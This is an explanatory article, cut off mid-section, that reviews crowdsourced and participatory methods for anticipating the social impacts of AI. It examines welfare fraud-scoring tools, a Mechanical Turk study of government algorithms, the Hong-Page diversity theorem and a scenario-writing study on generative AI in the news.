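# Crowdsourcing the Social Impacts of AI Systems, and Its Limits for Representing Affected Groups

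## What it means to crowdsource the social impacts of an AI system

Crowdsourcing the social impacts of an AI system means recruiting many people, usually through a website that pays them, and asking them to describe how the system could help or harm society. The respondents need no training in AI and usually have no tie to the organisation behind the system. Researchers use the method hoping to find effects that developers and experts overlook.

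Suppose a benefits agency plans a tool that scores each new claim for fraud by comparing it with past investigations. Claims with high scores would go to an investigator. Before building the tool, the agency pays 200 strangers on a website a few pounds each to read a one-page description and write down what could go wrong. Several worry about stolen bank details. A few expect the tool to unfairly target immigrants. A former delivery driver writes that his income changed every week, that he was always correcting his declarations, and that a computer would probably have treated this as lying.

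The agency is invented, but Amsterdam built a tool much like this one. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) follows the city's Smart Check model from its design in 2019 to its cancellation in November 2023. The city trained the model on historical data, with 15 data points per application, and had an employee check the result. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is now testing a model that picks out claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, for staff to review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). That is a narrower use than fraud scoring. In a written answer from October, UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the department said it does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation.

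### The basic terms

A social impact is an effect of an AI system on people, groups or institutions, good or bad, intended or not. In *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society*, Solaiman, Talat and colleagues (2023) focus more narrowly on "active, measurable, harmful impacts", which suits their purpose of telling people what to measure. The broader definition fits crowd studies better because respondents also mention harms that nobody yet knows how to measure, as well as benefits.

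An impact assessment is a process for identifying and documenting a system's likely effects, ideally before anyone uses it. *Anticipating Impacts* (Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger, 2023) uses the legal scholar Andrew Selbst's definition, in which the developer anticipates, tests and investigates potential harms, documents the findings, and publishes them or reports them to a regulator. A crowd can help anticipate harms but can't test for them, because testing requires access to the system.

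Crowdsourcing means collecting contributions from many people through an open call or a paid online platform. Most studies in this field use an online panel, a pool of people who have signed up to take paid studies on a site such as Prolific or Amazon Mechanical Turk. Because panel members chose to join, they form an opt-in sample rather than a random sample of the population.

Crowdsourcing social impacts is a form of participatory foresight, which involves people beyond the usual experts in imagining possible futures. Participants sometimes work in teams rather than alone online. For *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026), 40 people in 11 teams filled in a "futures wheel", a diagram of a technology's direct consequences, the consequences of those, and then a third layer. In both settings, the aim is to explore possible futures rather than predict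 them. *ECHO* (2025), a framework for anticipating AI harms, traces this aim to anticipatory governance, which asks people to consider a technology's plausible impacts while it is still early enough to change it.

Advocates of participatory foresight want cognitive diversity, meaning differences in knowledge, experience and ways of thinking within a group. This differs from demographic diversity. Two hundred people could match the national population on age, sex and ethnicity but all have salaried jobs, and they might all miss the delivery driver's problem.

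### Why experts overlook impacts

*Crowdsourcing Impacts* (Barnett and Diakopoulos, 2022) was an early test of the method on government algorithms. It gives three reasons why designers miss impacts or leave them unreported: the future is uncertain, the designers' position in society limits what they see, and they may have little incentive to disclose what they do see. The paper adds that cognitive biases distort expert predictions.

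Crowdsourcing helps least with uncertainty. Amsterdam's first version of Smart Check wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants and men too often. The team corrected the training data until Dutch and non-Dutch applicants were wrongly flagged at equal rates, but in the live pilot the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. Many laypeople would have said that the tool might discriminate, but probably none would have predicted which groups it would discriminate against, let alone that the bias would reverse.

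Researchers' narrow experience is a more promising reason to crowdsource impacts. For *That's important, but*, Do, Pang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 computer scientists at North American research universities about the unintended consequences of their work. All 20 thought it important to consider such consequences, and 18 recalled at least one case from their own work, but none looked for them proactively. Several assumed that work with good intentions was unlikely to do harm. Others relied on their university's ethics board, although US rules bar those boards from weighing effects on society at large. Doctoral students relied on a single adviser, who might be the only other person to examine the idea. One researcher discovered a problem only after publication, when strangers on Reddit commented on a video of the project, and changed research topic as a result. Crowdsourcing tries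 to gather this kind of feedback deliberately and before publication.

The evidence on incentives comes from companies that build large AI models. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) scored how much detail developers and outsiders gave when evaluating issues such as bias, privacy and environmental impact. On a scale from 0 to 3, developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64. The comparison somewhat favours outside evaluations, because the researchers found them by searching for evaluations but counted developers' release reports even if they contained none. That difference doesn't as easily explain why developers largely stopped reporting environmental impact after the third quarter of 2023. They had reported it before, so they evidently knew how. One interviewee said that companies often carry out an evaluation only if it helps sell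 the product, if it affects a business measure, or "if regulation forces us".

A developer who keeps quiet about a known harm, rather than failing to notice it, doesn't need a crowd to point it out. In that case, crowdsourcing helps only if someone else runs the study and publishes the answers.

The remaining issue is bias. *Expert biases in technology foresight* (Bonaccorsi, Apreda and Fantoni, 2020) reviews the psychological literature and identifies the parts of a foresight exercise where biases are most likely to arise. The biases it covers include anchoring (a first estimate pulls later ones towards it), overconfidence, the planning fallacy (people underestimate how long their own projects will take), desirability bias (people think an outcome is more likely because they want it) and the false consensus effect (people assume that others think as they do). At the benefits agency, a team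 that has spent two years on a fraud model may overestimate its chances of working because they want it to work. An analyst who would happily hand over their own bank statements may assume that claimants won't mind either.

Laypeople have these biases too. Faiella, Coletto and Corazza (2025), in *Seeing the Future Through Colored Glasses*, list 25 heuristics and biases in thinking about the future, none of them peculiar to experts. So there is no reason to expect a crowd to reason better than the team. The case for using one is that its members want different things and start from different assumptions, which makes their mistakes less likely to coincide with the team's. Panel members also answer alone, which should spare them the eight biases that Faiella and colleagues trace to social interaction. But they all read the same description, so they are all exposed to any slant in it.

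### Where lists of impacts usually come from

An agency that wanted a list of possible harms would normally use an existing one rather than ask strangers. Kieslich and colleagues describe how researchers have made these lists. Renee Shelby and co-authors derived five groups of harm from computer science papers, and Laura Weidinger and co-authors drew 21 risks of language models from scientific papers, civil society reports and newspapers. Mia Hoffmann and Heather Frase began with reports of incidents. Solaiman and colleagues brought together thirty experts from industry, academia, civil society and government for two workshops, then spent a year reviewing the literature on each resulting category.

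Kieslich and colleagues object that all of these methods are top-down, because they rely on specialists and on frameworks that specialists wrote. A literature review is also limited to what somebody has already studied, an incident report requires that somebody has already been harmed, and the results of a workshop depend on who is invited.

Still, the off-the-shelf lists are good, especially for a fraud-scoring tool. The Dutch government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, after using an algorithm to draw up risk profiles, and the cabinet resigned over it in 2021. An agency doesn't need to pay 200 people to learn that such a tool can discriminate. The crowd is useful for finding impacts the lists leave out, so the delivery driver's one answer may be worth more than the dozens about bias.

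### Discovery, prevalence and representation

People may commission such a study to identify possible impacts (discovery), to estimate how many people hold a concern (prevalence), or to have somebody speak for a group (representation). Each purpose requires different evidence, and the agency's 200 answers provide only one kind.

A single answer is enough to discover an impact. The agency can check the driver's point by looking at how the model treats claimants with irregular earnings, whether or not he is typical. More respondents help only by raising the chance that someone like him takes part. If a fraction p of the panel would think of a given impact, the chance that at least one of n respondents mentions it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For an impact that would occur to one person in a hundred, 20 respondents give an 18% chance and 200 give 87%. If only people who never join online panels would know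 of a problem, p is zero and no sample size helps, so the panel's failure to mention a harm is weak evidence that the harm doesn't exist.

The responses cannot establish how common a concern is among the public. If 30 of the 200 respondents, or 15%, write that a wrongful flag could delay someone's rent money, the agency cannot report that 15% of the public is worried about this. The figure would have a margin of error of about five percentage points if the agency had drawn the 200 at random, but they selected themselves, and the formula for the margin does not account for that. Even with a random sample, an open question records only what came to mind in a few minutes. Many of the other 170 might well have said yes if asked directly whether delayed payments concerned them.

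Suppose 40 of the 200 respondents receive benefits themselves. They know things the others don't, and their answers may be the best. But no other claimant chose them as representatives, they don't know one another, and they answered a question the agency wrote. They also have no way to object later to what the agency did with their answers.

Amsterdam's Participation Council, whose 15 members included benefit recipients and advocates, represented the interests of people on welfare. The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved Smart Check, but the council did not. Over three meetings, it got the city to use fewer variables and drop age. In March 2022, it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. It argued that only around 3% of applications were fraudulent, so the tool was disproportionate.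 The project's manager, Paul de Koning, thought there was "too much emotion in that group", and the city went ahead with the experiment.

An agency cannot extract a demand to stop, made on behalf of others, from 200 separate written responses, even if all of them are hostile. But the council's letter does not show how many of the city's roughly 35,000 welfare recipients agreed with it. Fifteen people can speak for a group without measuring its opinion, though political theorists dispute what entitles anyone to do so.

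### How a typical study runs

Researchers begin by describing the system, and their description strongly influences which impacts respondents raise. Fewer people will write about wrongful refusals if the agency's page mentions that an employee reviews every flag, and more will write about bias if it explains that such models can be biased. Researchers have to explain something, since respondents can't comment on a tool they don't understand. But as Jacob Metcalf and co-authors write in a passage that Kieslich and colleagues quote, "what is asked is a function of who is doing the work of asking".

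The next step is to recruit respondents. Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, asked 197 people on Prolific about ten uses of AI, including an AI interviewer that decides who is eligible for government support. They spread their recruitment across five ethnic categories and two age bands, paid 12 dollars an hour, and set minimum requirements for respondents' approval ratings and number of past surveys. Those requirements exclude careless respondents, but also newcomers. The benefits agency might also want a sub-sample of claimants, meaning a part of the sample recruited to represent that group. It could find them by prescreening, which means selecting people by the answers in their platform profiles, if the platform had asked whether they claim benefits.

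The researchers then ask open questions, so that respondents aren't limited to impacts the researchers already had in mind. Mun and colleagues asked whether each application should exist, had respondents complete a sentence giving their reason, and then asked what would change their minds. The last question is a good way to find impacts, because even enthusiasts have to name a condition under which the tool would be a bad idea. Kieslich and colleagues instead asked respondents to write a short story set five years in the future, a technique called scenario writing.

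Many of the answers are useless. Barnett and Diakopoulos discarded about a third of theirs, including any that amounted to "it depends" without saying on what. This filtering is necessary, but it requires judgement, and how much a mistake matters depends on the study's aim. Discarding one clumsy answer barely changes a percentage, but if that answer was the delivery driver's, the study loses its only discovery.

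Researchers then sort the remaining answers into categories, by hand or with software, using a codebook that lists the categories and the rules for applying them. Mun and colleagues, who were sorting kinds of moral reasoning rather than impacts, used OpenAI's o1-mini model and compared its output with 100 answers that three human annotators had classified. Agreement ranged from moderate to nearly perfect. They dropped one category, appeals to loyalty, because it came up too rarely to check. That is a small loss for a study of reasoning, but rare categories matter most in a study meant to find what others have missed, so somebody should read the answers in them in full.

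The last step is to compare groups. Mun and colleagues found that participants who knew more about AI ethics were less accepting of the applications. Small groups make such comparisons imprecise. Suppose that of the 30 people who wrote about delayed payments, 12 were among the 40 benefit recipients and 18 were among the other 160. That is 30% against 11%, a gap of 19 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 34 points, even if one treats the panel as a random sample. The agency could fairly conclude that claimants on the panel were more alert to the problem, but it would have little idea how much more.

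## Crowd workers' comments on government algorithms

Later studies cite Barnett and Diakopoulos as evidence that crowds are good at anticipating impacts. They studied an unusually broad set of material, made up of short written comments on several hundred algorithms that US government bodies use. Some of the comments mention consequences that a designer could easily miss. The paper's more general claim, that involving more people produces more insight, has much weaker support.

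### How the comments became 21 topics

The comments came from Algorithm Tips, a system that helps journalists find stories about government algorithms, and were not collected for an impact assessment. The system scrapes government documents every week, and people screen the results and write a short summary of each algorithm. Its definition of an algorithm is loose enough to include a spreadsheet or a paper scorecard, so not every entry is AI.

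Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then rated each algorithm for controversy, magnitude, societal impact and surprise, and explained each rating. For societal impact, they rated their agreement that the algorithm had the "potential to create negative impacts in society" from 1 (completely agree) to 5 (completely disagree). Between June 2019 and January 2022, workers wrote 15,300 explanations for their ratings of 765 algorithms.

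The researchers built a classifier to remove unusable explanations. Two people first judged 400 explanations as valid or not. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give), was only 0.63. They discussed their differences, judged another 200 and reached 0.8, after which one of them labelled 1,900 more alone. The researchers trained the classifier on 2,000 of these labels and tested it on the other 500. Of the test explanations it accepted, 82% were valid, and it accepted 92.5% of the valid ones. It kept 10,291 explanations, or 67% of the full set. If the test rates hold for the whole set, nearly one in five of the explanations it kept are invalid, and it removed about one in thirteen of the valid ones.

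Barnett and Diakopoulos then set aside the comments on controversy, magnitude and surprise, which didn't form coherent topics. That left 2,560 comments on societal impact, covering 745 algorithms. The algorithms had an average of 3.43 valid comments each, and only 20% of the algorithms still had all five.

The researchers sorted the comments with a topic model, which is software that groups texts by their wording and estimates how much of each text belongs to each group. They tried every number of topics from 1 to 100, read the output of the three versions that scored best for coherence and variety, and chose 53 topics. They dropped one topic that contained little more than phrases like "I think that" and merged the rest by hand into 21 broader topics of four types.

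| Type | Topics, with the share of comments assigned to each |
|---|---|
| Valence | neutral 46.1%, positive 44.2%, negative 5.6% |
| Societal domains | environment 42.8%, healthcare (non-COVID) 14.4%, COVID 8.2%, infrastructure 7.1%, fraud prevention 5.3%, public safety 5.2%, education 1.4%, mental health 1.1%, children 0.9% |
| Impact types | efficiency 25.6%, financial costs 21.9%, decision making 8.7%, sustainability 8.1%, risk assessment 7.8%, large scope 5.5% |
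| Algorithm concerns | privacy 24.8%, bias 9.5%, harmful results 9.5% |

A comment counted towards a topic if the model assigned more than 5% of it to that topic, which is a low threshold for comments of a sentence or two. An algorithm counted towards a topic if any of its comments did. The topics of bias and harmful results have the same average rating (2.59) and the same share of comments, so one of the two entries may be a copying error.

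### Most of the topics are not impacts

The three valence topics cover workers' overall opinions of the tool. A typical neutral comment, "It streamlines an already objective process", gives a designer no information about effects on people. Yet each comment like this adds one to the count of what the crowd "uncovered", and so does a comment from a worker who likes the tool.

Many of the societal domains only restate the algorithm's purpose. For example, one worker's comment that "nothing but good can come out of knowing the level of air pollution" counts under the environment domain. Decision making and risk assessment have the same problem, since most of these tools exist to make decisions or assess risks. Privacy, bias and financial costs are closer to effects, but a designer who learns that workers mentioned "privacy" still doesn't know whose data might leak, or to whom.

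The answers also lean towards approval. The mean rating was 3.5 and the median 4, and 61% of ratings were a 4 or a 5, meaning that the worker disagreed that the algorithm could do harm. This is partly because the corpus contains many environmental tools that few people would object to. The wording probably contributed too. Almost anything has the "potential" to create negative impacts, so workers who disagreed were presumably giving an overall verdict, which they had to defend by explaining why the tool was good. Workers often named some harms and concluded that the benefits outweighed them. The researchers classed most such comments as positive, so anyone looking for harms would have to read the positive comments too. Barnett and Diakopoulos suggest that future studies ask for positive and negative impacts separately.

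Fraud prevention scored especially well, with an average of 3.90. One worker supposed that everyone would be glad to hear that something was being done about fraud. This is worrying for anyone planning a benefits tool like Amsterdam's, because a crowd that approves of the goal may not think hard about the people the tool wrongly flags.

### The discovery curve

Barnett and Diakopoulos measured how much each extra reviewer contributed. They put each algorithm's comments in random order, counted the distinct topics raised so far after each comment, and averaged the counts over ten such orderings. The second column below gives these averages, and the third gives the gain from each added reviewer. The last column is a comparison that the paper doesn't make.

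| Reviewers | Topics found | Gain from the last reviewer | Topics expected from unrelated comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | | 3.0 |
| 2 | 5 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 1.5 | 6.9 |
| 4 | 7.8 | 1.3 | 8.2 |
| 5 | 8.7 | 0.9 | 9.2 |

The paper's discussion states that five reviewers uncover four times as much as one, but its own curve shows 8.7 for five reviewers and 3 for one, or 2.9 times as much. The fourfold figure may come from the lower end of the "2-3 areas" given for a single reviewer in the same sentence, since four times 2.2 is about 8.7. Without valence, one reviewer finds about two topics and five find a little over six, which is still less than four times as many.

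They also suggest that five reviewers may be enough. Whether that is true depends on how one defines saturation, the point at which further participants add few or no new categories. The fifth reviewer still added almost one new topic, which is not few compared with the three added by the first. In a small check on algorithms with more than five ratings, everything except the impact types seemed to level off at five, but valence has to level off quickly because it has only three possible values. The figure for the fifth reviewer can also be based on only about 150 algorithms, because it requires algorithms with at least five valid comments.

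A deeper problem with saturation here is that the categories are so broad. Once one worker has mentioned a biased dataset, no later comment about bias counts as new, even if it describes a different kind of bias. The comment from the delivery driver with irregular earnings would probably have fallen under bias, harmful results or financial costs. If other workers had already raised those categories, his comment would have added nothing to the curve, and a researcher watching the curve might have stopped recruiting before reaching him.

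The last column of the table is a check on whether the curve is evidence of cognitive diversity. It gives the number of topics we would expect if each comment were about a different algorithm, picked at random from the database. If a share pᵢ of all comments mentions topic i, then n such comments should cover Σ[1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ] topics on average. With the published shares, five such comments should cover 9.2 topics, whereas five comments by people who had read the same summary covered 8.7.

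So workers discussing one algorithm overlapped only slightly more than workers discussing five different ones would have. They may have noticed very different things about it, but the topic labels could also be noisy, or many of the comments could have been barely about the algorithm. The curve would look much the same in each case. Barnett and Diakopoulos similarly concede that, without further qualitative research, they may have measured "cognitive volume" rather than diversity.

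### Two examples, and what the labels leave out

The main example of the curve is an algorithm that estimates the economic effects of climate change in the United States. In one ordering of the reviewers, the first raised environment, financial costs and a positive verdict. The second added bias and a neutral verdict, the third efficiency, the fourth privacy and the fifth decision making. The running total of distinct topics and verdicts is therefore 3, 5, 6, 7 and 8.

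Two of the eight are verdicts on the tool. Another two, environment and financial costs, name its subject, the economic effects of climate change. The other four are bias, efficiency, privacy and decision making, and the paper doesn't quote the comments behind them. In the case of privacy, it is hard to see what risk a national estimate of climate costs would pose. The worker may have noticed a problem with the underlying data, or may have mentioned privacy because it is a common answer to questions about algorithms, and a designer would need to read the comment to know which.

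The second, much better example is a government tool that picked out factories at elevated risk for inspection. The topics reviewers raised included risk assessment and public safety, which the paper describes as "presumably top of mind" for the designer. They also included large scope, mental health and healthcare, because some reviewers had considered what would happen if the tool led factories to shut down unnecessarily. Workers could lose their jobs and health insurance, and their mental health could suffer.

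This is a real chain of consequences, and each link suggests something to check, such as how often an inspection closes a factory and how quickly a wrongly closed one can reopen. A team focused on accident rates could well have missed it. The reviewers' reasoning is the valuable part, but the labels omit it. Someone who saw only "Healthcare" next to a factory-inspection tool would more likely think of injuries.

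Some other comments are equally concrete. One worker feared that firefighters would neglect places that a fire-risk tool hadn't flagged. Another worried that false positives could lead officials to remove children from families where they were in no danger. A person could read all 2,560 short comments in a couple of days, and an agency that wanted to discover new concerns would do better to read them than to count topics.

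### What the crowd missed

Barnett and Diakopoulos compared their topics with a taxonomy of ethical concerns that Brent Mittelstadt and co-authors published in 2016. It has six entries. The crowd clearly raised misguided evidence, meaning biased data. It raised inconclusive evidence and unfair outcomes less specifically, through the topic of harmful results. The authors could not match any topic to the other three:

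- inscrutable evidence, when people can't tell how an algorithm reached its output
- transformative effects, when algorithms change society more broadly
- traceability, or who is responsible when something goes wrong

They attribute the first gap to the workers' lack of expertise and the brief descriptions they read, and the second to a tendency to think on a smaller scale. On traceability, they point out that the task didn't ask whom to hold accountable. That explanation is incomplete, because a quarter of the comments raised privacy, which the task didn't ask about either. A more likely reason is that people are used to worrying about privacy when computers are involved, but fewer have had to find out who is responsible for an automated decision.

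The gaps may also come partly from the topic model. The smallest topic, children, covers about 23 comments, so a concern that only five or ten people raised would probably have been grouped into a larger topic. This seems to have happened at least once. A comment quoted under large scope describes a transformative effect, though vaguely, warning that such algorithms can change people's shopping and eating habits and "shift power centres".

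The study can't establish whether the crowd saw anything that experts would have missed, because no experts did the same task and nobody asked the algorithms' designers what they had already considered. The algorithms were all already at some stage of deployment, so the study also doesn't show whether a crowd can help before a design is settled. The authors acknowledge both limits. They also recommend trying other groups of people, which matters because Mechanical Turk's workers are not a cross-section of the public, and a handful of them will seldom include anyone from a small affected group.

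### Can a diverse group beat an able one?

Without a comparison with experts, the case for the crowd has to rest on a general argument for cognitive diversity. The most famous one, which Barnett and Diakopoulos don't cite, is a model by the economist Lu Hong and the social scientist Scott Page in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). The model has 2,000 possible solutions arranged in a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. A problem solver is a list of three step lengths. One with the list (1, 4, 11), standing at point 194, checks point 195, then 198, then 205. It moves whenever it finds a higher value and stops when none of its three steps leads to an improvement. In a group, the next member continues from where the last one stopped, and the search ends when nobody can improve on the current point.

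With step lengths of up to 12, there are 1,320 possible solvers. Hong and Page compared the ten that did best alone with ten picked at random. Over 50 trials, the best ten reached an average value of 92.56 and the random ten 94.53. With step lengths of up to 20, the averages were further apart, at 93.52 and 96.08. The best solvers tend to use the same few steps, so they get stuck in the same places, while a random group has more ways to get unstuck. The random group also benefits from the solvers being close in ability. In one typical run, the best solver scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3.

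Hong and Page added a theorem. It assumes that solvers never make a solution worse, that no solver always finds the best solution, that any other solution can be improved by at least one solver, and that a single solver performs best on average. Under these conditions, a large enough random group will beat an equally large group of the top performers from a big enough pool.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson thinks this theorem amounts to very little. Her *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) first shows that the theorem is false as stated, because it needs a further assumption that no two solutions have equal value. She then illustrates the corrected version with a die whose faces stand for six solvers, number 1 being the best. Fifty throws will almost certainly include all six solvers, who by assumption always find the answer together. Keeping the best fifty of 10,000 throws instead gives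 an "able" group of fifty copies of solver number 1, who by assumption sometimes fails. The theorem therefore shows only that everyone together does better than one person alone. An employer can't clone applicants, and ten people painting a house would divide the work, which ten copies of an algorithm wouldn't do.

She objects that the random group won the simulation because randomness helps searches, not because of diversity. When she built groups with the highest possible diversity score, they did worse than the median random group. This part of the critique has held up less well. *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) reports that groups whose members together covered as many different step lengths as possible clearly beat the random ones. Maximising Hong and Page's score didn't help because it is a poor measure of that coverage.

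But Grim and colleagues also found a serious limit. When values are completely random, a solver that does well on one problem has no advantage on the next, so the "best" solvers are just lucky. When neighbouring solutions had similar values, some solvers did well on problem after problem, as real experts do, and groups of the best usually beat random groups by a small margin. Random groups did better again when there were many more step lengths to draw on. Another replication, *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, concludes that the models give no reliable evidence of whether or when diversity beats ability.

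Listing impacts is a different task from any of these. The Mechanical Turk workers had no single best answer to reach and never saw one another's comments. The group's list was everything that anyone wrote. If three engineers each name nine harms, and eight are the same for all three, they name 11 in total. Three laypeople who each name only five, with no overlap, name 15. This argument needs neither clones nor a theorem, so Thompson's objections don't undermine it. It is trivially true that several people name more harms than one of them does. But the argument does require laypeople's lists to overlap much less than experts' lists, and only a study with both groups can show that.

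The Hong-Page model assumes that solvers never make a solution worse and that they all rank solutions the same way. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) makes the second assumption explicit. Real contributors add mistakes as well as insights, so somebody has to separate them. They also disagree about what counts as a harm. For example, closing a dangerous factory might ruin its workers but please its neighbours.

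Grim and colleagues' results suggest, by analogy, dividing the work between specialists and outsiders. A few specialists should cover familiar harms such as data leaks well, because knowledge of these harms carries over from one system to the next. Outsiders are more likely to be useful for harms that depend on unusual circumstances, and it would be better to choose them for their different experience than to take the first five who accept the task.

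Barrett (2025), in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*, accepts that the theorem doesn't literally apply in realistic cases but defends its "baton-passing" mechanism, in which one person continues where another got stuck. He argues that this can work even among people with different values. It may be worth trying in a crowd study, by showing each worker the earlier comments and asking what would happen next. One worker might think of the needless factory closure, the next of the lost job and a third of the lost insurance. But the answers would no longer be independent, and an early mistake could mislead everyone after it.

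## Scenarios written by residents, content creators and technology developers

In scenario writing, one person describes a whole chain of consequences, whereas Barrett's baton-passing would build the chain from several people's comments. Writing a story requires more than naming a harm such as "privacy" or "bias", because a character needs a reason to use the system and something has to happen as a result. In the summer of 2023, Kieslich and colleagues used scenario writing to ask how generative AI (software that produces text, images, audio or video) might harm the news. Following a recommendation from Barnett and Diakopoulos, they recruited different groups of people so that they could compare what each group wrote.

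The comparison between groups is much weaker than the paper's conclusions suggest, mainly because each group received a different instruction.

### The task and the fee

Respondents had to write a fictional story of about 300 words showing how generative AI could create "risks or negative impacts" for the news. They had to set it five years ahead in the society where they lived, and include characters with motives and a plot that led to some impact. The instructions covered only harms, so the study has no list of benefits to compare them with.

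Before writing, respondents read a page about the technology that named three limitations: inaccurate output, an inability to cite sources properly, and bias. All three appeared in the final list of impacts, and inaccuracy and bias were among the few impacts that appeared in every group's stories. Respondents might well have raised these limitations in 2023 without reading the page, but the study had no comparison group to test this.

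The survey required at least 1,000 characters and blocked pasting. Respondents could write in their own language, and the researchers translated the results with DeepL. Each respondent received £11, a fee based on the Dutch minimum wage. The researchers promised another £2 to those who wrote the best tenth of the stories, judged on whether they were creative, specific, believable and plausible. That bonus averaged 20p per respondent, so it probably affected the writing less than the fee did.

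### Recruiting three groups

The researchers recruited 52 people for each group through Prolific, all fluent in English and living in the European Union. They treated EU residents in general as news consumers, reasoning that nearly everyone there comes across the news. For content creators, they selected people whose profiles listed a current or former job in journalism, creative writing, or copywriting, marketing and communications, and for technology developers, people who worked in the "information technology" sector.

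A trial launch attracted too many people from poorer countries, where a flat £11 goes further. The researchers therefore sorted the member states into three bands by average salary and gave each band 17 places in each group. (Three extra responses, which Prolific had failed to count, brought the total from 153 to 156.)

This spread the sample across wage levels better than across countries. In the final sample, Poland and Portugal account for 18 of the 35 residents and 46 of all 119 respondents. Nationality also affected the plots. Some Polish respondents wrote about Russia's war against Ukraine and the disinformation around it. Twelve of the 41 creators lived in Poland, compared with six of the 43 developers, so an apparent difference between the professions could partly be a difference between countries.

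The next table shows how the number of stories fell from 156 to 119. The paper gives only a total for suspected AI use, but the split can be calculated by subtraction.

| Group | Recruited | Off-topic | Suspected AI use | Analysed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 52 | 12 | 5 | 35 |
| Content creators | 52 | 4 | 7 | 41 |
| Technology developers | 52 | 4 | 5 | 43 |
| Total | 156 | 20 | 17 | 119 |

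The off-topic stories had nothing to do with the news or with generative AI. The other 17 excluded stories showed at least two of four warning signs, such as a very short writing time. These exclusions removed a third of the residents' stories and about a sixth of the developers'. The remaining residents understood the technology well enough to write about it, so they were probably more like the other two groups than EU residents in general are. In all three groups, most people were white and had a degree.

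### Ten themes and fifty impacts

Two of the researchers separately coded 30 stories, ten from each group, and merged their categories. One of them then coded the other 89 stories, adding categories where needed, and the whole team settled the final codebook by discussion. The codebook has fifty impacts in ten themes. In the table, R (residents), C (creators) and D (developers) show which groups' stories the researchers recorded each impact in.

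| Theme | Impacts |
|---|---|
| Media quality | inaccuracy RCD, sensationalism RCD, bias or lack of diversity RCD, loss of human touch CD, credibility CD, clickbait CD, reframing CD, lack of fact-checking CD, over-personalisation CD, attribution RC, accountability RD, journalistic integrity D, blurring of journalism and advertising C, explainability C, superficiality R, ethics R |
| Labour | job loss RCD, competition RC, loss of revenue RC, unemployment RD, changing job roles R |
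| Trustworthiness | telling fact from fiction RCD, mistrust RD, over-reliance on AI RD, media fatigue R, information chaos C |
| Social cohesion | polarisation RCD, social divide RD, discrimination RD, real-world conflicts CD, dissatisfaction C |
| Political | fake news RCD, political consequences RCD, manipulation RD, opinion monopoly R |
| Well-being | addiction RC, reputation RC, physical harm RD, mental harm R |
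| Legal rights | legal action CD, copyright R, freedom of expression D, lack of regulation D |
| Autonomy | loss of orientation R, machine autonomy R, loss of control D |
| Security | hacking D, cybersecurity R |
| Education | literacy RCD, critical engagement R |

Media quality and economic harms were the most common themes in the scenarios. Most of the fifty labels would have been familiar to anyone who followed the news in 2023, and Kieslich and colleagues attribute the agreement on disinformation and job losses to public debate.

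As with the Mechanical Turk comments, the details of the scenarios are more useful than the labels. The researchers also coded how each harm came about, and found that the same harm often had different causes. Some characters spread fake news on purpose, while others adopted a tool without expecting it to make mistakes. Others knew about the mistakes but used the tool anyway, because they feared for their jobs or their employer wanted more articles for less money. One creator's character, Alejandro, has to choose between using an unreliable AI and doing slower research himself. An editor who reads that story learns that accuracy training won't help much if the deadlines stay the same.

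None of the 119 stories mentions the environmental harms of AI, although experts' lists include them. The researchers cite other studies that found little public awareness of these harms, but they also acknowledge that their task directed respondents' attention to the media. The instructions defined the "news environment" as the production, distribution and consumption of news, so a respondent who worried about the electricity use of data centres had no obvious reason to mention it. An organisation that cares about such harms would have to ask about them or have a specialist add them.

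### What each group stressed

According to Kieslich and colleagues, residents, content creators and technology developers all wrote about jobs, politics, legal rights, education and social cohesion, but residents stressed well-being and trust in the news, creators stressed the quality of journalism, and developers raised security. Developers also proposed by far the most technical fixes, such as automated fact-checkers and self-correcting models, while creators put more weight on copyright protection.

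The coding supports this account only in part. Creators raised 12 of the 16 media-quality impacts, but developers raised 11 and residents seven. The paper attributes security concerns to developers, yet its example, about criminals who hack a radio station, comes from a resident. Copyright appears only in residents' stories, though creators brought it up afterwards, when asked in the survey what could be done about the harms.

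The group marks look unreliable because some of the quotations contradict them. "Lack of regulation" is marked for developers only, but the paper quotes a creator who describes legislation as "severely lagging behind". "Changing job roles" is marked for residents only, though one developer wrote about journalists who had to learn the new technology or lose their jobs. Superficiality is not marked for creators, though a creator called the AI's words "shallow". A missing mark may therefore mean only that the coder filed a passage under another heading.

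Even with perfect coding, the marks in the table would show little about rare impacts. The paper does not say how many people in each group raised each impact. If two of the 119 respondents mention an impact and their group has no influence on whether they do, both will still belong to the same group about a third of the time, and the table will show the impact as a concern of that group alone. An impact mentioned by only one person will always appear this way.

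Taken at face value, the table has nine impacts that all three groups raised and 20 that only one group did. Residents raised 33 of the 50, developers 30 and creators 26, so the smallest and least specialised group produced the longest list. A study of these 35 residents alone would have missed 17 impacts. But 84 more residents might have supplied many of those 17, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from including other groups and how much from including more people. Drawing many random sets of 35 stories from all three groups and counting the impacts in each set would test this with the existing data. If the mixed sets typically contained no more than 33 impacts, mixing the groups would have added nothing beyond the effect of having more participants.

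### Would labels have changed the story?

After writing their scenarios, respondents read about a transparency rule from the draft EU AI Act, under which anyone who publishes AI-generated content must clearly say so. They then said whether this rule would change their scenario. The researchers sorted the answers into seven categories, and the table gives the three largest. Judging by the percentages, the researchers classified 110 answers.

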